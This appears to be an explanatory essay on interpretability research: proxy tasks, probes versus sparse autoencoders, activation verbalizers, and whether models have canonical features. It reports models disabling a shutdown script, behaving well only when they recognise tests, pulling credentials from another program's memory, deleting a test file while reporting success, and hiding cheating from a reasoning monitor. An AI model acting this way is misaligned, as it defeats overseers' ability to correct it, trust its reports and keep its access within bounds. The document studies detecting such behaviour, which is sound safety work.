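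The team now asks researchers to choose a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, and then a "proxy task", which can be measured on today's models and should track progress towards that goal. If the goal is to find hidden aims in future systems, one proxy task is the exercise that encouraged Amodei, in which teams looked for a flaw that another team had planted in a model. A proxy task can also be a prediction. Someone who thinks they know why a model deceives a user should be able to name a small change to the prompt that will stop the deception.

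Nanda wants ambitious reverse engineering to face the same kind of test, and he admits this is controversial. Gao's test, which replaces activations with predicted ones, measures faithfulness directly, whereas Nanda would ask what the explanation lets someone do.

The team also recommends trying the simplest method first, even if it doesn't involve looking inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a series of maths problems and told partway through that it would soon be shut down. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This explanation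 may not hold for every model, since another group found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification.

A weakness of judging by tasks is that a method can succeed for the wrong reason. Nanda gave an example in the 80,000 Hours interview. Researchers had edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the edit passed some demanding tests. For instance, the model gave directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower. The edit seemed to have replaced one stored fact with another, but later work found that the model also answered "Rome" when a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born. The edit had apparently added a signal so strong that it drowned out other facts. Only someone with a theory of what the edit did would have thought to ask about Obama.

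A commenter under Nanda's post objected that the most important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for their use, and gave the example of Newton, who could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he had developed it. In the post, Nanda responds to a similar objection. He agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but he expects researchers to do too much of this anyway because they enjoy it.

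### A model that recognised its tests

Nanda's main example comes from Anthropic. When the company ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 through its existing tests for misaligned behaviour in 2025, the measured rate unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to Nanda, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction for this awareness by comparing the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases.

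The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model, and they didn't need a list of its features or a circuit. The pair of prompts also worked better than sparse autoencoders, although people had hoped autoencoders would provide cleaner directions for abstract concepts like this one.

The model's true rate of misbehaviour could be higher than the measured 8%, because the steering only partly removed the awareness. It could also be lower, because the direction might include something related to misbehaviour itself, in which case subtracting it could cause the behaviour that the tests then found. Nanda raises this problem but doubts that it explains the result. He also reports, however, that several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone. The measured rate therefore depends on which direction researchers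 choose, and choosing the one that produced the most misbehaviour would bias the result.

Anthropic repeated the exercise with better controls on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes three directions, one for recognising a test, one for noticing monitoring, and one for behaving differently when observed. The researchers subtracted each direction from an early version of the model. As a control, they also subtracted directions from unrelated pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving.

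Subtracting the three test-related directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. Effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The control directions had smaller effects, or effects that the researchers could not distinguish from chance.

The controls make it unlikely that just any disturbance of the activations would have had the same effect. They don't rule out the problem Nanda describes, because a sentence about a train is unrelated to misbehaviour as well as to tests. A direction built from prompts about misbehaviour that don't mention tests would have been a better control for that problem.

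The Sonnet 4.5 case does establish that a score of 0% was not good evidence of a well-behaved model. Researchers specifically suspected that the model was recognising its tests, and a rough tool was enough to support that suspicion. The case gives less support to the team's advice on how to do research. Nanda says the work began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The Assistant Axis also came out of a month or two of exploration without a clear goal. Nanda thinks Lindsey's team can work like this because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models.

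### Ordinary probes against sparse autoencoders

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the DeepMind team compared two probes for detecting that a user wants something harmful. One was an ordinary linear probe, which uses all of a layer's activations. The other could use only a few features from a sparse autoencoder. They expected the second to hold up better on unfamiliar prompts because, if the autoencoder's features matched the model's real concepts, a probe restricted to a few of them should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

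They used a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 and trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text added to get around a model's refusals. Some prompts contained harmful text but made a harmless request, such as counting its words. The 3,850 prompts in the final test came from other datasets and had different jailbreaks and different harmless requests, such as repeating the text in capitals.

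The ordinary probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature did much worse and could not fit even the training prompts. Probes that used about 20 features fitted the training prompts and did well on similar ones, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap for single features.

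Part of the problem was that the autoencoder had lost information. When the researchers trained another ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, it scored only about 0.002 lower on prompts like those in training, but 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar ones. A reconstruction that looks nearly perfect on familiar prompts can therefore be noticeably worse on new ones.

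This was one concept in one model, and harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts that no small set of features could capture. But other results are similar. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes over a wide range of datasets, and Smith and colleagues report that the autoencoder versions rarely did best. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on useful tasks. However, an Anthropic team studying biological misuse found a slight advantage for autoencoder features, which Smith and colleagues attribute to how that team combined signals from different parts of a prompt.

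Earlier in the DeepMind project, the autoencoder helped the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless prompts included questions. An ordinary probe would probably have learned this accidental difference without anyone noticing. The researchers corrected the data before comparing the two methods, so the probe also benefited from the discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar flaws with simpler methods, so the autoencoder may not have been necessary even for finding this one.

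Nanda concludes that autoencoders are good for finding things nobody has thought to look for, but that a researcher who already knows what to look for should collect examples and train a probe. He is cautious about one of the best-known successes, the exercise with the planted flaw. The team that found the flaw fastest had an autoencoder, but the successful teams also had the model's training data, which included some obviously suspicious documents. Some solutions amounted to an elaborate search through that text.

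Even a very good probe is only a first filter. Suppose 100 of a million prompts are harmful, and a probe catches 99 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 10,000 prompts, fewer than 1% of them harmful. The probe is still useful because developers can run a slower, more expensive check on those 10,000 prompts when they could not afford to run it on all one million.

### A feature that worked against its label

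A feature used to monitor a model has to fire at the right times. Using the feature to control the model also requires knowing what effect it has on the model, which a label based on when it fires can misdescribe.

Anthropic found an example in an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. A user had asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials to sign. When the user insisted that it had done this before, the model searched the system for credentials and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of another running program. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points and peaked when the model proposed reading that memory.

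When the researchers strengthened the feature, the model searched for credentials much less often, because it stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused. The feature's label suggests that the model should have become more reckless. Weakening the feature also reduced the search, because the model didn't consider looking in memory and went on with the task by ordinary means. In some other situations, a moderate increase in a feature of this kind led to more misbehaviour and a larger one led to less.

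Anthropic thinks such features represent both the forbidden action and a sense that it is bad. At low strength, the feature could evoke the action, while at high strength it could trigger refusal. The researchers report that the ten emotion directions most similar to this feature were all negative, with "hateful" and "disgusted" at the top. But the highest cosine similarity was only 0.13, which is probably more than chance would produce in a space with thousands of dimensions but leaves most of the feature unexplained.

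Emotion directions also had surprising effects. Steering the model towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked. Steering it towards frustration or paranoia made it deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions. A developer who relied on the labels might have made the model calmer to make it safer, and so made it more destructive.

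The researchers also found that the same feature often had different causal effects at different stages of training, which made it hard to trace changes in behaviour to particular features. Findings about what features do may therefore have to be checked again after every round of training, a problem for anyone trying to combine them into an account of the whole model.

The same kind of features worked well as alarms. Anthropic chose features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and flagged training transcripts on which one of them fired more strongly than on 99% of a comparison set. After automatic filtering, people read the most worrying cases. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature had fired while the model searched for files that would show how its work would be graded. People could see the problem by reading the transcript, without knowing what the feature did.

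### Activations turned into sentences

Features and probes both give a number that someone has to interpret. Anthropic also uses an activation verbalizer, a version of the language model trained to write a short description of what the activations at one token represent. With it, a researcher doesn't need to choose a concept beforehand or guess a label from examples.

The descriptions can be wrong. Anthropic warns that a verbalizer may invent details, and does not count the tool as mechanistic, since the descriptions don't explain how the model computes anything. Its researchers trust a concept only if it appears consistently in the descriptions, preferably at several tokens. Repetition is a good safeguard against random inventions but a weaker one against systematic errors, because a verbalizer that makes a wrong inference at one token may repeat it at the next.

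In one training episode, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The model's text never referred to grading, but on about 10% of tokens the verbalizer described thoughts about a grader, including worry about a penalty for deleting tests. The prompt had told the model that most of its reward came from passing the tests, so its activations very likely held something about grading. It is harder to tell whether the model was weighing its chances of being caught, as the descriptions suggest. The researchers did not test whether these representations affected what it did.

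They also used the verbalizer to estimate how often the model recognises a test without saying so. They removed scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation and examined the model's turns in the rest.

| | Share of turns in the simulated tests |
|---|---|
| No sign of recognising a test | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous | 9.4% |
| Signs of recognising a test | 7.6% |

In most of the 7.6%, the model did not mention the test in its text. In about 2,700 turns of real coding work inside the company, the verbalizer's output showed signs of test recognition in only seven, or roughly 0.3%, so it does not produce such signs indiscriminately. But the two settings differ in other ways too, and Anthropic notes that false signs might be more common in real work with higher stakes. A probe built to detect the same thing agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. When two measures of the same thing disagree this much,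 at least one is often wrong, so the exact percentages deserve little confidence, and the transcripts that both tools flagged are better evidence.

### What a silent detector can show

Most of these successes are claims that something is present. For example, a team suspected that a model recognised its tests, or an alarm led someone to a transcript in which the model had broken a rule. Anthropic also claims that the internal activity of a later model, Mythos 5, indicated awareness that its reckless actions were transgressive. An incomplete account can support such claims because people can check them by running an experiment or reading the transcript, and what the account leaves out often does not matter.

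A claim that something is absent depends on what the account leaves out, as two episodes in the Mythos Preview card illustrate. In one, the model ran a database search that was too broad and saw an answer it had been told not to look up. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the mistake was genuine. In the episode with the deleted test, no feature for awareness of graders appeared either, but the researchers suspected that their autoencoder was too small to have learned one.

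Both readings are reasonable, because a detector's failure to fire is informative only if there is good reason to think it would have fired had its target been present. Features for cheating did fire later in the database episode, which shows that the autoencoder had learned them and that they could have fired earlier. There was no similar evidence that it had learned features for graders.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one in ten models of some kind deceives its developers, and that a detector flags 80% of the deceptive models and 5% of the honest ones. The probability that a model is deceptive then rises from 10% to 64% if it is flagged, and falls to about 2% if it is not.

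Now suppose the 80% figure comes from known forms of deception, and half of all deceptive models use a form that the detector never catches. An alarm still raises the probability of deception to 47%, but getting no alarm now lowers it only to 6.6%, so most of the reassurance is lost. Developers usually can't tell which situation they are in, because they can't test a detector on forms of deception that nobody has thought of.

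In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda says he no longer expects interpretability to show that a model isn't deceptive, because researchers will never understand enough of a model to rule deception out. He doesn't think any other method can either. He hopes instead to detect deception with medium reliability and to combine several methods.

Combining methods helps more when they miss different things. If a second detector misses the same deception as the first, the probability of deception is still about 6% when neither detects any. If the second detector catches 80% of every form of deception, and the two make their errors independently, that probability falls to about 1.5%. The verbalizer described a grader that the autoencoder missed, which suggests that these two tools miss somewhat different things. But both read the same model's activations, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent.

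### Whether the signals will last

People who favour the ambitious programme can reply that shallow signals are useful only up to a point. As a reader commented under Gao's post, developers who use a signal to improve a model also reward the model for hiding what the signal detects. A probe works only because some pattern in the activations usually accompanies the thing it is meant to detect. Under that pressure the pattern may stop accompanying it, and the signal would then become less reliable the more developers relied on it.

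Nanda concedes much of this. If developers trained a model to keep a deception probe's score low, he says, the model might stop being deceptive, or it might learn to represent deception in a form that is harder to study. He cites an OpenAI experiment in which researchers trained a model not to show signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The model still cheated a good deal but stopped writing about it.

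He answers that developers should avoid training on these signals. Without such training, a model gets little feedback on whether it has escaped detection, and he expects internal signals to be much harder to evade than a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. He describes this as a personal bet. Anthropic followed a similar rule with Mythos Preview and never used feature activations directly as a training signal.

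The rule reduces the pressure but doesn't remove it. Anthropic sometimes corrected training problems that its monitoring had revealed, which is a sensible use of the monitoring. But if developers keep changing the training until the monitoring stops finding problems, they may also favour models whose problems it misses. They could guard against this by keeping some detectors out of these decisions and using them only for a final check.

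The argument about pressure also applies to deeper accounts until they are nearly complete, because a behaviour could go unnoticed in whatever part of the model an account leaves out. Supporters of the ambitious programme would have to show that deeper partial knowledge stays reliable under pressure for longer than a probe does. Following Nanda's own standard, researchers could test this by building a probe and a more detailed mechanistic detector for the same harmless behaviour, training copies of a small model against each, and measuring how long each detector keeps working.

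## Whether there are clean units beneath the neurons

A complete account of the kind Olah hopes for needs a list of features that belong to the network itself. If the superposition hypothesis is right, such a list exists, and researchers who can't find it need a better method. If it is wrong, they can still break activations into readable pieces, but those pieces will depend partly on the method, and another method might give a different list that is just as good.

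*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Most of the evidence on whether language models have canonical units comes from sparse autoencoders.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, has an encoder, a wide hidden layer and a decoder. Researchers train it on the activations of another model, which stays fixed. If x is the model's list of activations, hidden unit i outputs

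fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ),

where training sets the weights wᵢ and the constant bᵢ. Each hidden unit also has a direction dᵢ of its own. The decoder multiplies each direction by its unit's output and adds up the results, plus a constant list c:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The hidden units are the SAE's learned features, and there are usually many more of them than there are numbers in x. If the directions have length 1, training minimises the average of

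L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which keeps most of the hidden units at zero on any one input.

Suppose a model has two neurons that can output negative numbers, and an SAE has learned three directions: Canada at (0.8, 0.6), sheet music at (0.8, −0.6) and chemistry at (−1, 0). The first neuron is mixed because it outputs 4 both for Canada at strength 5 and for sheet music at strength 5. The encoder's weights are (0.5, 1) for Canada, (0.5, −1) for sheet music and (−1, 0) for chemistry, and its constants are all zero.

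| Present in the text | Activations | Canada | Sheet music | Chemistry | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | (4, 3) | 5 | 0 | 0 | (4, 3) |
| Sheet music | (4, −3) | 0 | 5 | 0 | (4, −3) |
| Both | (8, 0) | 4 | 4 | 0 | (6.4, 0) |

In the last row, the SAE attributes 3.2 of the mixed neuron's output to Canada and 3.2 to sheet music, and leaves 1.6 unexplained.

The penalty matters because the same activations can be written exactly in many ways. The list (4, 3) is 5 units of Canada, or 6 units of Canada plus 1 of sheet music plus 1.6 of chemistry. With λ = 0.2, the penalty is 1 for the first version and 1.72 for the second, so training favours the first. The method assumes that the description with the lowest penalty is also the one the model uses.

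The penalty also makes the SAE understate features slightly. Lowering Canada's output from 5 to 4.9, for example, adds 0.01 to the squared error but reduces the penalty by 0.02. Newer designs avoid this. A TopK SAE has no such penalty and keeps only the k largest outputs. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more features than others, and JumpReLU sets each output to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

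### The results that raised hopes

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer language model and found features for things such as Arabic script and DNA sequences. It was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model. Templeton and colleagues tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet, using three dictionary sizes. They called a feature dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

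| Learned features | Dead | Live, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

The researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, compare each feature's description with text on which the feature fired, and rate the match from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (cleanly identified). For the four features they examined most closely, strong activations nearly always matched the description, and weaker ones matched less well. They had chosen these four because they were straightforward, but randomly chosen features also scored significantly better than randomly chosen neurons. The features also weren't just copies of neurons, since 82% of a random sample had no correlation above 0.3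 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

The most impressive examples are features that fire selectively and, when changed, alter the model's output in a matching way. One feature fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also fired on division by zero. When the researchers strengthened it, the model reported an error in code that had none. When they set it to a large negative value, the model gave the output that faulty code would have produced without the fault.

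These ratings measure precision, and Templeton and colleagues found recall much harder to measure. They did show that the list of features was incomplete. The model could name every London borough, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. Concepts that appeared more often in the training text were more likely to have their own feature. They estimated that an SAE would need about a billion live features to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

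Templeton and colleagues therefore showed that an SAE can find directions that are easier to interpret than neurons and that affect the model's behaviour. They didn't show that another SAE would find the same ones. The survey by Barez and colleagues lists ways that SAEs fail, some of which bear directly on whether there is a true list of directions to find.

### Features that split, and features that go silent

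Larger SAEs often divide a feature into narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. A San Francisco feature in Templeton and colleagues' smallest SAE became two features in the next and eleven in the largest. Splitting alone is weak evidence against clean units, because a larger SAE has room for more detail and a network could well represent both the city and its neighbourhoods.

A bigger problem is that the general feature may stop firing where it should. Suppose a model represents Canada and Ottawa by directions at right angles, and a sentence about Ottawa activates both at strength 1. An SAE with one unit for each is penalized for a total activation of 2. If the Ottawa unit instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reproduce the same activations alone with an output of √2, or about 1.41. This cuts the penalty by 29% and loses no information, because Ottawa never appears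 without Canada. But the Canada unit no longer fires on the sentence about Ottawa, a problem called feature absorption. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, cite an example from Chanin and colleagues, in which a specific feature for the token "lion" can keep a feature for words starting with L from firing.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) measured a similar case in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained SAEs of different sizes on embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, and looked for features that detect a word's first letters. The table shows recall on words with four different beginnings.

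| Word begins with | General "a" feature, SAE of 512 | General "a" feature, SAE of 2,048 | Narrower feature, SAE of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ah | 100% | 100% | none listed |
| ab | 96% | 24% | 87% |
| ap | 88% | 34% | 89% |
| as | 99% | 39% | 78% |

The larger SAE's general feature still activates where no narrower feature covers the same words, but elsewhere it mostly doesn't. The label "words beginning with a" would therefore be wrong most of the time for three of the four groups.

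In the Ottawa example, the clean features exist by construction and the penalty hides one of them, so the method alone can cause absorption. Results from Peng and colleagues also suggest that the method is responsible. The general feature recovered in still larger SAEs, and the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many features per input as the largest ones.

CLIP's United States neuron has similar gaps for American cities, and no SAE produced them. A network itself might therefore represent some general concepts without their more specific cases.

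The problem is worse when two features always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that no method based on reconstruction alone can then reliably separate them without further assumptions. Researchers would have to find new text in which one feature occurs without the other, or change the activations and see whether the two features have different effects.

### Features made of other features

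Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find canonical units by moving learned features between SAEs of different sizes. They used eight SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small and two trained on Gemma 2 2B. If adding a feature from a larger SAE reduces a smaller one's error, the smaller SAE was missing that information, and if the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented it. Many features reduced the error, including one for the phrase "make sure" that had no close match in the smaller SAE. The smaller SAEs were therefore incomplete, which is to be expected whether or not canonical units exist.

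Their second test is more damaging to the idea of clean units. They took the 49,152 directions of a large GPT-2 SAE and trained another SAE, with 2,304 features, to rebuild them. An Albert Einstein feature broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To check whether such parts were informative, they had a language model read descriptions of a feature's parts and pick the feature from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

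The Einstein feature is therefore not atomic in a geometric sense, but there are two arguments that it could still be a single unit. First, the decomposition explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions. Second, in *Toy Models of Superposition*, features that often occurred together ended up with similar directions when the network had few dimensions for the number of features. Einstein's direction could be close to the science direction for that reason, even if the model represents him as one unit. A better test would remove only the "German" component and check whether the model can no longer give his nationality but can still describe his physics.

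Other combinations clearly come from the training objective. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, six features are enough to describe any coloured shape. An SAE with room for nine can instead learn a feature for each combination, such as "blue square" or "red circle". It then uses one feature per input instead of two, the same reduction as in the Ottawa example. Leask and colleagues conclude that larger SAEs probably won't converge on a canonical list of features, though they are unsure whether one exists.

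The sparsity setting may explain part of their result. As their GPT-2 dictionaries grew from 768 to 98,304 features, the average number active on a token stayed between 35 and 44. Training strongly favors combining features when a large SAE can use only about 40 at a time. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, raised the number of active features from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew.

### The error that remains

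In Leask and colleagues' series of GPT-2 SAEs, the squared reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14 as the dictionary grew 128-fold. The first doubling reduced the error by 18% and the last by 6%. Leask and colleagues also replaced GPT-2's activations with each SAE's reconstructions and measured how well GPT-2 predicted text. On a scale where 0 is its performance with the activations replaced by their average and 1 is its performance with them unchanged, the score rose from 0.876 to 0.970.

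A long tail of rare features would produce a curve like this, since each doubling would add features that occur less often and so remove less error. A part of the computation that no list of directions can capture would also produce one. The error should keep falling towards zero in the first case and level off above zero in the second. The curve for GPT-2 doesn't extend far enough to distinguish the two cases.

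### A different list from each run

SAE training starts from random weights, so training twice is a simple check on whether the resulting features reflect the model or the random start. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They matched each feature in one SAE with one in the other, and counted it as shared if the two had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. For an SAE with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. For a smaller SAE on Pythia 160M, the figure was 42%.

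Many of the features found in only one run were still interpretable. One in Pythia responded to abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865 on a test where guessing scores about 0.5. The most similar feature in the second run responded to something different.

Paulo and Belrose's results with nine SAEs on Pythia suggest that there is a core of features that most runs find and a large remainder that is nearly always new. If each run drew a different sample from a much longer true list, and every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in each other run, only 0.58⁸, or about 1%, would be missing from all eight. The actual share was about 35%.

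Features that rarely fired were the least likely to be shared between runs, which fits the idea that there are many rare features and each run finds a different sample of them. But many features found in only one run fired fairly often, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. The training problem also has many local optima, and each run can settle into a different one.

Stability depends heavily on the SAE's design. Older SAEs, trained with the penalty in the formula above, agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies with smaller dictionaries of that type reported that over 90% of features were shared. The method must therefore cause at least some of the instability. But higher agreement isn't proof of true features, because a penalty that rewards absorption could produce the same distorted feature in every run. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced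 it, which is hard to reconcile with the expectation that bigger SAEs converge on the model's own features.

### Scores that random networks can match

High interpretability scores do not settle whether there are clean units beneath the neurons. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, so the models had learned nothing. A language model described the SAEs' features, then used the descriptions to predict which tokens would activate each one. In many settings, the scores were close to those for the trained model, especially for the larger models. They dropped to about chance only in a control where the same word got a new random list of numbers each time it appeared.

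The structure that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds may come from the text itself. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, where z lists which properties of the text are present. Multiplying by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is a sparse sum of new directions with the same z. A layer with random weights therefore preserves much of the structure that an SAE looks for, so the SAE may describe the text correctly without revealing anything the model has learned.

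Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores didn't reflect. In the trained model, features in later layers were less tied to single tokens, while features from the random models stayed simple in every layer. They don't claim that SAEs fail to find anything learned. Their result shows a weakness in how researchers score features, but it provides little evidence about whether clean units exist.

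Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

| Test | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
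| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This result is less damaging than it looks, because "partly random" directions can still learn a lot. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a freely learned component of length 0.6. That is large compared with the overlap between two random directions, which is typically only about 0.02 in the 2,304-dimensional space of one of the models tested. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, one SAE's explained variance fell to 0.58, and the score for editing facts fell to around 0.6. Accuracy in detecting concepts hardly changed, which suggests that with tens of thousands of directions, some will match almost any concept by chance.

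### When the true features are known

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic data, where the true features were known. They created 3,200 feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, generated activations by adding about 20 of them at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE with the correct number of features and sparsity. When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three kinds explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, with BatchTopK finding only 3.

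An SAE can reconstruct activations well with the wrong directions because a large dictionary always has some that partly match a given activation. In 100 dimensions, the nearest of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with the activation. That direction by itself accounts for roughly 12% of the activation's squared length, and an SAE can combine about 20 directions.

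In a more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

This result is the best evidence that failures of SAEs don't count strongly against clean units, because most of the methods missed units that were present and as clean as the hypothesis requires. It also undermines any argument that an SAE must have found the true features because its reconstruction is good. Finding the units in real networks is probably harder, since the made-up features occurred independently of one another.

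One of the four methods, the Matryoshka SAE, was proposed as a fix for splitting and absorption. It is named after nested Russian dolls because the first part of its dictionary must reconstruct the activations on its own, as must each larger part that contains it, up to the whole dictionary. This favors general features in the first part. In Korznikov and colleagues' test, it recovered a few more moderately common features than the other designs but missed some of the most common ones. The test had no hierarchy of general and specific features, so it doesn't show how well the design deals with absorption.

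Another fix is to train two SAEs together and push them to agree. Paulo and Belrose cite work in which this improved TopK SAEs. It may well produce better features, but agreement between the two SAEs is then no longer evidence that the features are real.

### Features that need more than one direction

All of these SAEs are built on the assumption that a feature is a single direction. Leask and colleagues describe a counterexample that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2, where a group of learned features together reconstructed the names of the days of the week as points on a circle. As with the circle of months described earlier, an SAE that gave each day its own direction could reproduce all the points but would not capture their order.

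Even the number of directions is arbitrary for a quantity that varies continuously, such as the time of day. An SAE could cover the circle of times with twelve directions, or equally well with twelve others, each turned by 15 degrees. Two runs would then produce different lists although the network had stored the same thing. Paulo and Belrose suggest this might be one source of the differences between their runs.

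Unlike absorption, this defect would remain in a perfectly trained SAE. It counts against the idea that a network is a list of separate directions. But a circle of weekdays is simple enough for a person to understand, so it could still be a clean unit of a different kind. Besides directions, researchers would need a method that can find planes and curves, and they don't know how much of a language model consists of these shapes.

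### The strongest recent case for a true list

Peng and colleagues assume that a true list exists and work out what SAEs should then find. They write a model's activations as f(x) = Az(x), where the columns of A are the feature directions and z(x) has at most K nonzero entries. They also assume that the directions are distinct enough for z to be recoverable and that features occur in every combination. Under these assumptions, they prove that A is essentially the only efficient dictionary. No other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer features per input, and any dictionary with fewer features in total must use at least 2K of them on some input.

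They illustrate this with someone who always sees a tree beside a pavement and invents one word for both. The word saves effort until a tree appears alone and the person needs a second word meaning "without the pavement", which cancels the saving.

The second theorem covers dictionaries too small to hold every feature. With a suitable sparsity setting, such a dictionary should recover the features that are common enough compared with everything it leaves out, and a larger dictionary should keep these and add rarer ones. So features should persist as SAEs grow, SAEs trained on different text should share the features common in both, and general features should eventually return alongside specific ones.

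They tested these predictions on two embedding models, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 73% of the directions in one model's 4,096-feature SAE, and 69% in the other's, had a match in every larger SAE. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of directions matched. For principal components, an older method of finding directions that doesn't assume sparsity, the share that matched was mostly 0% and never above 15%. Features for places and species, like those for first letters, were easiest to find in the two largest SAEs.

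The largest SAEs also seemed to separate some mixtures. A "transform" feature in the 4,096-feature SAE fired on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the robots in the Transformers films. In the largest SAE, different features covered most of these senses. But Peng and colleagues used the largest SAE's features as stand-ins for true ones, and those stand-ins might be mixtures too.

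These results are the best evidence so far that there is something stable to find, and they contradict the view that every change of dictionary size produces a new list. But the theorem guarantees much less than the experiments found. If the frequency of the i-th feature falls as 1/i², for example, the number of features guaranteed to persist grows only as the square root of the dictionary size, so the theorem doesn't explain why 70% of features persisted. A persistent feature may also come from the text rather than the model, as Heap and colleagues' random networks suggest. Finally, an embedding model compresses a whole text into one list of numbers for comparison with other texts. The activations a chatbot uses to choose its next word may be less orderly, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs agreed less in language models of that kind.

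### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could begin with a small language model and a set of artificial activations whose features they know. The artificial activations should include complications that real ones probably have, such as a long tail of rare features, specific features that occur only with a general one, and a few circular features. Researchers would use this set to choose an SAE design and decide how much data and computing it needs. A method that can't recover the known features should not go on to the next stage.

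They would then train SAEs of increasing size on the language model, using several random starts and several text datasets at each size, and do the same for a copy of the model with random weights. Paulo and Belrose warn that SAEs with the same random start can look more alike than they should, so each SAE would need its own random start. They would mainly measure the share of the model's activity that recurring features explain, because counting features would give one that fires once in a million tokens the same weight as one that fires constantly.

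If the model has a true list, this share should keep rising towards 100% as the SAEs grow, as it would for the artificial activations. Researchers should also be able to use the descriptions of features that recur in the trained model but not in the random copy to predict those features' effects, and removing part of a supposedly atomic feature should not neatly remove part of a concept. If there is no such list, the share should level off well below 100%, even though the same method with the same resources recovered the known features in the artificial set. Adding circles and other shapes would then show whether the missing activity has some other tidy structure.

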